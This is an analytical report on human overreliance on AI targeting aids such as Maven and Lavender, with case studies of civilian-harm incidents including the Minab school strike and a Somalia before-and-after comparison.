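
### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what participants could check and whether they had made up their minds before they saw the advice.

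| Experiment | Did participants answer before seeing the advice? | What else could they go on? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | The visible features of the aircraft | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No | Details supplied with the proposed strike | Soldiers approved fewer strikes from AI than from people |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes | A brief memory of the symbol | People usually followed random advice |
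| Dobos and colleagues | No | The video itself | Labels had no detectable effect |

Access to other evidence seems to matter most. The cadets and the Australian trainees could look at the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, and wrong advice seldom or never swayed them. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on, and they usually gave in. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but Holbrook's own results fit it. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident in it beforehand, compared with about 49% for those who gave in.

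The low rates of overreliance among cadets may therefore not apply to lawyers and commanders whose only source of information is the shared display.

Forming a view before seeing the advice might help, because it gives people something to compare the advice with. It did not protect Holbrook's participants, who all answered before they heard from the robot. It could also make people stubborn when the machine is right. None of the four experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

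People's stated attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to how they use its advice. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think it more accurate than people. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for other differences between participants, neither general trust in AI nor background in AI predicted whether a participant followed wrong advice. The trust result suggests that a questionnaire about trust would be a bad way to choose who reviews targets. The background result does not rule out the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because Kahn and colleagues tested only for a steady rise or fall.

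The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. The aircraft survey gave people seven or ten seconds, and the Australian clips lasted about 20. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time once the images disappeared, yet they deferred the most, presumably because extra time helps little without more evidence. No participant faced anything like the danger on the Vincennes, where stress seems to have made people misread a correct display rather than defer to it.

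High stakes may make people less likely to over-trust AI. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the Israeli participants were most sceptical of AI when civilians were at risk. Both results suggest that people hesitate to kill on the advice of a machine. But volunteers in a simulation may be more or less cautious than staff in a headquarters that approves real strikes every day, and simulations alone can't show which.

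All these experiments also tested individuals who were free to decide how far to trust the machine. Patriot crews, by contrast, had guidance that favoured the automatic mode and training that rewarded speed. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force can order its staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies, and that the resulting mistakes would not come from any individual's bias. An officer who would be sceptical in a survey may still approve a nomination if the unit's procedures treat the system's identification as sufficient.

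### What months of use might change

The closest thing to a long-term study is *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months. Of these, 41 were assigned a robot and 21 a human. The advisers helped the cadets gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in a realistic command-and-control simulation.

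At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to saving all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians. After they chose, their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half changed their answer, 48.8% of those with the robot adviser and 47.6% of those with the human one. The adviser then recommended saving the civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

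The cadets were open to persuasion by a familiar robot, but no more than by a familiar person. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so it cannot rule out that some cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no right answer, so a cadet who changed a moral judgement after hearing an argument may have been thinking carefully, not making a mistake like accepting a false target identification.

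None of these experiments tested what happens when people rely for a long time on a targeting system that is nearly always right. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft survey, and the robot in Holbrook's experiment answered at random. Participants had a few minutes, or at most a dozen decisions, to form a habit. In civilian laboratories, people check a machine less after it has performed consistently for a while, so short experiments with unreliable advice may well understate overreliance in the field. But they could overstate it if experienced officers learn where a particular system tends to fail.

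A very reliable system is a hard case because it will usually be right when it and the officer disagree. Suppose an officer judges targets correctly 90% of the time and the system does so 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is right in 92% of their disagreements. An officer who always defers to the system will be right more often than one who never does, but will also approve every false target it proposes. To do better, the officer needs some evidence about the particular target that shows whether this is one of the 8% of disagreements in which the system is wrong.

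The experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. Participants always received an image to judge or a strike to approve, so they had no chance to miss a target or a group of civilians in this way. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their study. The gap matters for systems such as Maven, which filter what an analyst sees.

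A realistic test would be slow but possible. If a system makes one error in 1,000 nominations and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will encounter an error about once every 20 working days. A hundred officers working for 60 days would encounter about 300, enough to measure how often officers catch errors and whether they get worse at it over time. The test would have to use simulated targets or old cases with known answers, so that the researchers know which nominations are wrong. The officers would also have to do it as part of their ordinary work, because people who know they are in an experiment about trusting AI will probably check more carefully than usual.

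## How speed and volume weaken human review

An officer who reviews 50 target nominations in a ten-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Twenty officers can review 1,000 a day. If faster software sends them 5,000 a day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each, perhaps enough to read the summary and glance at a picture but not to telephone someone who knows the street.

This assumes that only one person reads each nomination. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander from the same group of 20 all have to read it, each has 48 seconds. A single commander who approves all 5,000 has about seven seconds for each.

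The staffing and hours here are invented, but the two volumes come from reporting on Maven.

### How fast targeting has become

GZERO Media reported, from an interview with Katrina Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The increase may rest on one person's estimate, because CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain in speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, to an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official quoted in Manson's book. It is also unclear what "processing" a target includes.

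Actual numbers have been much lower. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that during the war in Ukraine, Maven helped the 18th Airborne Corps pass 70 possible targets to the Ukrainians on some days and 267 on the busiest. In Iran, after a much faster first day, US forces settled into 300 to 500 targets a day by the third week, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Probasco describes an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each.

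Fewer people are now involved. The corps' team of 20 has outperformed the 2,000-strong cell of 2003, according to the NGA's director in Breaking Defense (2025). Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in the cycle leading to a strike where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person's role was becoming supervisory. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before Maven had language models.

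Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that software speeds up some steps more than others, which can make human review look like the cause of delay. Suppose staff used to spend 47 hours gathering information about a target and one hour reviewing it. Review took 2% of the time, so rushing it saved little. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the same review takes 98% of the time, and a commander who wants to go faster has almost nothing else to cut. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to reduce time and staff among the main risks of these systems. They also warn that officers may cross-check less because they think the software "already cross-checks everything".

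### What volume does to mistakes

The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve is

wrong approvals = nominations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose that 5% of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers with 12 minutes for each nomination miss 20% of the wrong ones. With 1,000 nominations a day, they approve ten wrong targets a day (1,000 × 5% × 20%). Now suppose that the volume rises to 5,000 a day, and that reviewers with 144 seconds for each nomination miss 60% of the wrong ones. They then approve 150 wrong targets a day (5,000 × 5% × 60%).

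These error and miss rates are illustrative. In the Wharton experiment, a time limit made people worse at finding the right answer themselves, but this does not show how often a hurried targeting officer would miss an error. Even if the reviewers stayed as careful as before, 50 wrong targets would get through instead of ten. With hurried reviewers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3% to bring that number back to ten.

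If reviewers approve every sound nomination, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 1% to 3%. A commander who looked only at the success rate might not see much of a problem, because 97% of approvals are still correct. The artillery targeter who told Manson about clicking "accept, accept, accept" would have been right 19 times out of 20 with this system.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

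It's hard to keep the share of alarms that are wrong as low as 5% when most of what the software examines is civilian. Suppose a vision model examines 10,000 objects in and around a town, and 1% of them are military. The model is 95% accurate on both military and civilian objects. It flags 95 of the 100 military objects, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right.

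The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of objects that are military, s the share of military objects that the model flags and f the share of civilian objects that it flags by mistake. An officer who hears that the model is "95% accurate" may assume that each alarm has a 95% chance of being right. That would be true if half the objects were military, as they might be on a stretch of front line, but not in a town.

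Analysts can reject false alarms before they become nominations. But to reduce the share of wrong nominations to 5% in this example, they would have to reject 490 of the 495 false alarms and keep all 95 correct ones. Developers could instead improve the model, but for 90% of its alarms to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one civilian object in 1,000.

The military share of what the software examines, b, can also fall during a campaign. Forces tend to strike the obvious military sites first. If they then use software to search more widely for the rest, a larger share of what it examines will be civilian. If b dropped from 1% to 0.2%, fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct, even though the model would still score 95% in tests.

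Published results for Maven are not detailed enough for this calculation. According to Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Neither figure separates false alarms from missed objects. CSIS also writes that Maven has improved dramatically since its 2023–24 exercises.

### Lavender and Gospel

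The most detailed allegations of hurried review come from Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published investigations by Yuval Abraham into two targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender. According to Common Dreams' summary of the reports, Gospel picks out dozens of buildings and other structures a day, while Lavender marks people.

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp", according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Another Israeli intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all",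 according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

According to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, Lavender reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%. That rate is presumably the share of people on the list who did not belong there. Gaza has over two million residents, so the list would have been several times longer if the system had screened most of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the civilians. On this reading, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking that a target was male would not have protected any of the men among them.

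Twenty reviewers working ten-hour days could get through 37,000 names in just over a day if they spent 20 seconds on each name, or in about a month if they spent ten minutes. The army could therefore have reviewed the names somewhat better by waiting or assigning more people, though ten minutes may still be too little to establish that someone is a combatant.

Checking the name carefully once would not be enough. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification (deciding who may lawfully be attacked), classification (deciding whether a particular person is one of them), and identification or location (deciding where that person is now). An officer could be right about the first two and still approve a strike on a house that the person left yesterday.

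The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the reports. According to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF called their information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the IDF also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that they rejected "outright" the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. However, Nover writes that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists. In November 2023 they had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

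The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The IDF described what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they and their colleagues did, and officers may not have time to follow the rules. Whether Lavender "identifies" operatives or only helps an analyst to do so may depend on how closely the analyst checks its output. But the two sides flatly disagree about how much checking took place, and the IDF's statements included no review times or error rates that could settle the question. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person and may not be typical. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli personnel were more sceptical of an AI system than of human analysts, which is some reason to doubt that deference was universal. However, the experiment did not reproduce the pressure of working through thousands of names in the first weeks of a war.

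Better review would not have prevented all the harm in Abraham's account. The Washington Times also relayed the claim that the army had authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians to reach a senior Hamas official. If that is true, people chose to accept those deaths, which could have happened even if every name Lavender produced had been correct.

### Too many lawful targets

Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that fast target production is dangerous even if every target is lawful. The law of war does not require a force to attack everything it may lawfully attack. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike more targets. AI weakens this last limit. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a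 day, which would be 18,250 in a year.

Proportionality, the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, applies to each attack separately, so total harm can keep growing even if every attack complies. If each strike were lawful and killed one civilian, the human-led process would lead to 100 civilian deaths in a year and the AI system to 18,250.

In principle, the rule should become harder to satisfy as the list grows, because the last target on it is usually worth less than the first. But someone has to judge how much less each target is worth, and a reviewer with 144 seconds is unlikely to do that well. A long list can also distract commanders from asking what the strikes are for. Manson told Hendrix that the United States had struck a huge number of targets in Iran without achieving its declared aims, and cited former defense secretary Jim Mattis's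 remark that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

The scholars Renic and Schwarz go further than Shany and Shereshevsky, writing in a passage quoted by Opinio Juris that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". The claim is too broad for systems in general, since a force can also use AI to tell civilians from combatants more accurately, but it fairly describes what Abraham's sources said about Gaza.

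As one remedy, Shany and Shereshevsky consider a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The rule could make a strike presumptively unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

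The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky acknowledges. It is an open question whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI, or would still attack everything its human analysts could find. The campaign against Iran doesn't settle this. US forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day with a system that could reportedly process 5,000, so something other than the supply of targets limited the strikes. It may have been the commanders' judgement, which would mean they still showed restraint when using AI, or it may have been a shortage of aircraft or munitions, in which case the limit will last only as long as the shortage.

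### When speed gives reviewers more time

Faster software could also improve review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that when software plans ammunition deliveries in minutes, staff can use the saved time to act sooner or to review the plan and explore alternatives. Targeting staff have the same choice. At 500 nominations a day, the 20 reviewers in the opening example would have 24 minutes to review each one.

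The time available for judgement depends on how many people a command keeps. If all 2,000 people in the 2003 cell had spent 3% of their time on analysis, Drew Cukor's estimate for the years before Maven, they would have done about 600 hours of it in a ten-hour day. Twenty people can do at most 200 hours, even if software gathers all the information. Cukor's estimate was rough and not specific to that cell, and many of the cell's staff presumably never analysed targets. Still, a command that cuts its staff a hundredfold may end up with less human analysis than before.

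Keeping enough reviewers need not be very expensive. A command would need 84 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 nominations a day, which is more than four times as many as 20 but a small fraction of 2,000. Outsiders can't tell whether US commands keep enough reviewers. Manson told Hendrix that the public would need to know how long the military spends on each decision, and how many sources it uses to check each target, to judge whether targets are adequately vetted.

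If a command keeps only 20 reviewers, it could have them concentrate on the hard cases, provided they can tell which ones are hard. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 nominations are wrong, and the software marks 1,000 nominations as doubtful. The reviewers spend ten minutes on each doubtful nomination and miss 20% of the errors among them. That leaves 30 seconds for each of the other 4,000, where they miss 90% of the errors.

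| Wrong nominations among the 1,000 marked doubtful | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| 200 of 250 | 85 |
| 107 of 250 | 150 |
| 50 of 250 | 190 |

Giving every nomination 144 seconds led to 150 wrong approvals, so sorting helps only if the fifth of cases marked doubtful contains more than about 43% of the errors. If the software marks cases no better than chance, as in the last row, sorting increases wrong approvals.

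Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates of AI classifiers "often dubious", because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Sorting by confidence may work for blurred images and unusual vehicles, but a clinic that the database still lists as a warehouse looks like an ordinary warehouse, so it would probably be among the 4,000 that get 30 seconds.

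## The Minab school strike and the record of AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, while children were in class. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

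There is no final death toll. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, puts it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes that day. Of these, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Iranian Red Crescent puts the toll at 175.

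The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary assessment in March found it at fault, as The Public's Radio reported. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full Pentagon report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November the Pentagon had still not given an official cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed an article in The Atlantic. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous officials who could describe only part of the inquiry.

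### How the school passed every check

The school's land had once belonged to the Guard base next door. Central Command worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relayed New York Times reporting. The same report dates the barrier between the school and the base, and the school's separate entrance, to 2016. Commercially available satellite images show the walls and entrances in place by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the site's conversion earlier, more than a decade before the strike.

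The school was also easy to find without a satellite. Reuters showed that it had a website and years of other online activity, in an investigation The Business Standard ran as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The school was on Google Maps too, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, the Slovenian outlet 24ur's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. All this evidence was independent of the American database, and much of it was free. Somebody had to look at the site again and change the entry to get it into the database.

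At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. This was probably the best chance to prevent the strike, because it came seven years before the strike and required no new intelligence collection. A planner who opened the target folder in 2026 would have seen no sign that the remarks existed. In 1999, the Chinese embassy's correct address had failed to reach the people planning strikes in much the same way.

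Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with many other potential targets. It was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. No published account establishes whether Maven had a recent image of the school, or whether anyone asked it to compare that image with an older one.

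People then reviewed the target. They finished by asking whether it was lawful, whether there was enough intelligence, and whether the force had taken reasonable precautions to protect civilians. According to 24ur's summary, they answered yes to all three. Investigators found high confidence at every stage that the site belonged to the Guard. If each reviewer was relying on the same entry, their agreement was no further evidence that the entry was correct.

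The imagery specialists were the reviewers best placed to find outside evidence. Military experts told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that reviewers would normally take another look at a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if they noticed an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one here. A new wall looks anomalous only to somebody who knows it is new, so reviewers may have needed the comparison to see a reason to request it.

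They also had little time. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts had to fit into days, and Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. In an explainer on the Bloomberg findings, The New Indian Express attributes the rush partly to the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war.

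The timetable alone doesn't explain why nobody found the school. Checking 1,000 targets on a public map and a search engine, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or one long day for eight people. Analysts could have searched the map by coordinates, without knowing the school's name. Central Command could probably have assigned eight people to this check if anyone had thought the list needed it.

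The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had the job of looking for civilians near proposed targets. They mapped the surroundings, assessed who might be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The teams grew out of a 2022 plan. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the department hired about 166 people under that plan. Hegseth dismantled most of this work before the war. Several teams together lost about 90% of their staff, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

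No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and officials attributed the lack of one to both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. At ten minutes a target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken one person 167 hours; ten people would have needed about 17 hours each, which is demanding but possible. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. But a review would have started by asking where the local children go to school, which is likelier to reveal a school than asking whether a listed military site is still valid.

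The UN mission's account differs from Bloomberg's because the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the reviewers had a second piece of evidence that seemed to support the old classification. That evidence would have been weak, because some pupils were children of Guard officers, so an officer's presence nearby would not show that the building was military. The available accounts do not give the source of the intelligence about the commander.

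The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, committed with awareness of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if there were missiles elsewhere in the compound, that would not explain why the Americans aimed at the school.

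### The dispute over AI's part

In the first weeks, Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Over 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the war. They asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*.

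Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, answered a week later that people were to blame. They said the school was on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had either missed the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school or failed to add this information to the database. Albergotti wrote that AI "would not be likely to make" this error, since software can take in far more information than the people who maintained the list.

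Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such software often come to understand it differently from how the contract describes it.

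These accounts may be compatible. Albergotti's sources explained how, long before the war, the wrong entry got into the database and stayed there. Bloomberg's sources explained why nobody caught it in February 2026. People could have made the original mistake and then checked for it less carefully because they thought the software was checking. Palantir may also be right that Maven did not malfunction. If Maven was never meant to detect old records but its users believed it did, those records could have gone unchecked even though the software worked as designed.

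The reported behaviour resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flight experiments, except that the students' aid was designed to announce the events they missed. If Palantir's account is right, Central Command staff were waiting for an alert that the system was not built to give. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

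The published reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. It also does not show how many people at Central Command relied on Maven in this way, or whether any of them handled the Minab target. All the sources may have had reasons to shift blame, since military officials may prefer to blame a supplier or a budget cut, and the supplier has a product to sell. The full report might settle some of this if it includes records of who opened the target folder, when they opened it and what they looked at.

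### Whether a slower, human-only process would have caught it

If Central Command had used no AI but kept the same database and deadline, the reviewers would have read the same classification and probably approved the target. The Belgrade planners made much the same mistake without AI.

Without Maven, however, staff might not have prepared 1,000 targets in time, and a shorter list might have left out the school even if nobody had discovered the error. This is far from certain. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command and the database assigned the school to the Guard, so a command that could strike only 200 targets on the first day might still have chosen the school.

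Several more weeks of review might not have led the reviewers to the playground, since a slow, human process had already had nearly ten years to find it. People compiled the target list over decades and military lawyers scrutinised it, yet the entry stayed the same after the walls went up and the analyst wrote the note. Extra weeks might still have helped, because people may look harder at a target when a strike is close, but this history suggests that the reviewers would have had to spend the time on something other than rereading the folder.

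A slower process would probably have caught the error if it had included a fresh comparison of satellite images, a search of public sources or a review by the civilian-harm team, because any of these would have brought in evidence from outside the database. A faster process with the same steps might have caught it too, and software is well suited to some of them, such as comparing two images of every target on a list.

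Albergotti's claim that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on old targets with known errors. Many sites change in ten years, so a program that flagged every target with a new wall might have given reviewers hundreds of warnings, and a new wall at a military base is not suspicious in itself. The painted playground was better evidence, but spotting it would have required either a model trained to recognise playgrounds or a person to look at the image.

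People also make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Crootof cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof writes that in both cases the operators interpreted ambiguous information as evidence that the target was legitimate. Targeting would therefore not be safe without AI, though AI could still make it worse.

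### Two strikes with a known AI role

Researchers seldom know which strikes used AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI has made targeting more or less dangerous to civilians. Two of the cases where they do know come from Iraq and Syria, and neither is easy to interpret.

In early February 2024, US aircraft struck targets in Iraq that a senior US official later said computer vision had helped identify. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in strikes that the United States has acknowledged as AI-assisted. The military later accepted that it had "more likely than not" caused two civilian deaths, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

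Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether the strike that killed al-Rawi had relied on AI, a spokesperson answered that the military had "no way of knowing". If the military keeps no record of which strikes used AI, it cannot work out whether those strikes killed more or fewer civilians than other strikes, or learn from the ones that went wrong.

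The other case dates from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book to describe Maven's part in the raid. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle some distance away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

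A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected the claim that they were civilians harmed in the raid. It opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside it. A test of detection accuracy would count this as a success for Maven, because it found something that people had overlooked. But the men were in danger only because somebody noticed them and then had very little time to find out who they were.

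### Early Maven use in Somalia

Shabibi has also made the only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a theatre of war. Manson reports that Maven's computer vision reached the US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept published the results on 18 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

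| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Alleged strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike, calculated from the rows above | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

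The increase in harm per strike is the more interesting result because it bears on whether targeting became less accurate, but the evidence for it is weak. The rate rose from one in seven strikes (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent of one another, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. One or two very deadly strikes could also change the average number of deaths considerably.

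The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. According to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), reported air strikes increased dramatically after President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. The previous rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The new rules required less certainty and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, as *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also describes. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, dates the American escalation from July 2017, five months before Maven arrived.

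Looser rules alone could produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Intercept's article acknowledges the looser rules and a greater use of private contractors. It also concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. Some of the 153 strikes may not have involved Maven.

A better comparison would include a country where the rules changed in the same way but the military did not use Maven. If harm per strike rose equally in both countries, the rules would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also compare strikes in Somalia month by month to see whether anything changed in December 2017 that had not already changed by the summer. But with so few strikes a month, only a very large effect would be detectable.

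Manson's book reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. The accuracy figures are also too old to be much of a guide to the models that Central Command used in 2026.

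*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi's (2026) version for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion for Somalia, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, which some readers will infer from the headline.

### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

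The best argument for AI-assisted targeting is that software could prevent some civilian harm by helping people tell a family car from a military vehicle, or a school from a barracks. According to Crootof, experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI to prevent such mistakes. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, so a force also has military reasons to want such software.

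This shows what AI could do if a force used it that way, but it is not evidence that AI has prevented any deaths. Even a large improvement in accuracy can be outweighed by an increase in the number of strikes. If misidentification causes a share m of civilian harm, the software prevents a share x of misidentifications, and the number of strikes grows by a factor g, then

civilian harm after ÷ civilian harm before = g(1 − mx)

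With m at one half, as in Afghanistan, software that prevented half of all misidentifications would cut the harm per strike by a quarter. Total harm would still rise if the number of strikes grew by more than a third. In Somalia the number of strikes grew by a factor of 2.4, so even software that prevented every misidentification would have left total harm about 20% higher. This assumes that incidents of each kind kill the same number of people and that the extra strikes are as dangerous as the earlier ones.

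Supporters could answer that more strikes may end a war sooner or deter one. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to avoiding wars and to protecting civilians in them, but its published reply includes no figures. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth had called the campaign against Iran the "most lethal and precise air power campaign in history". Central Command would not estimate the civilian death toll, which is needed to check the claim of precision.

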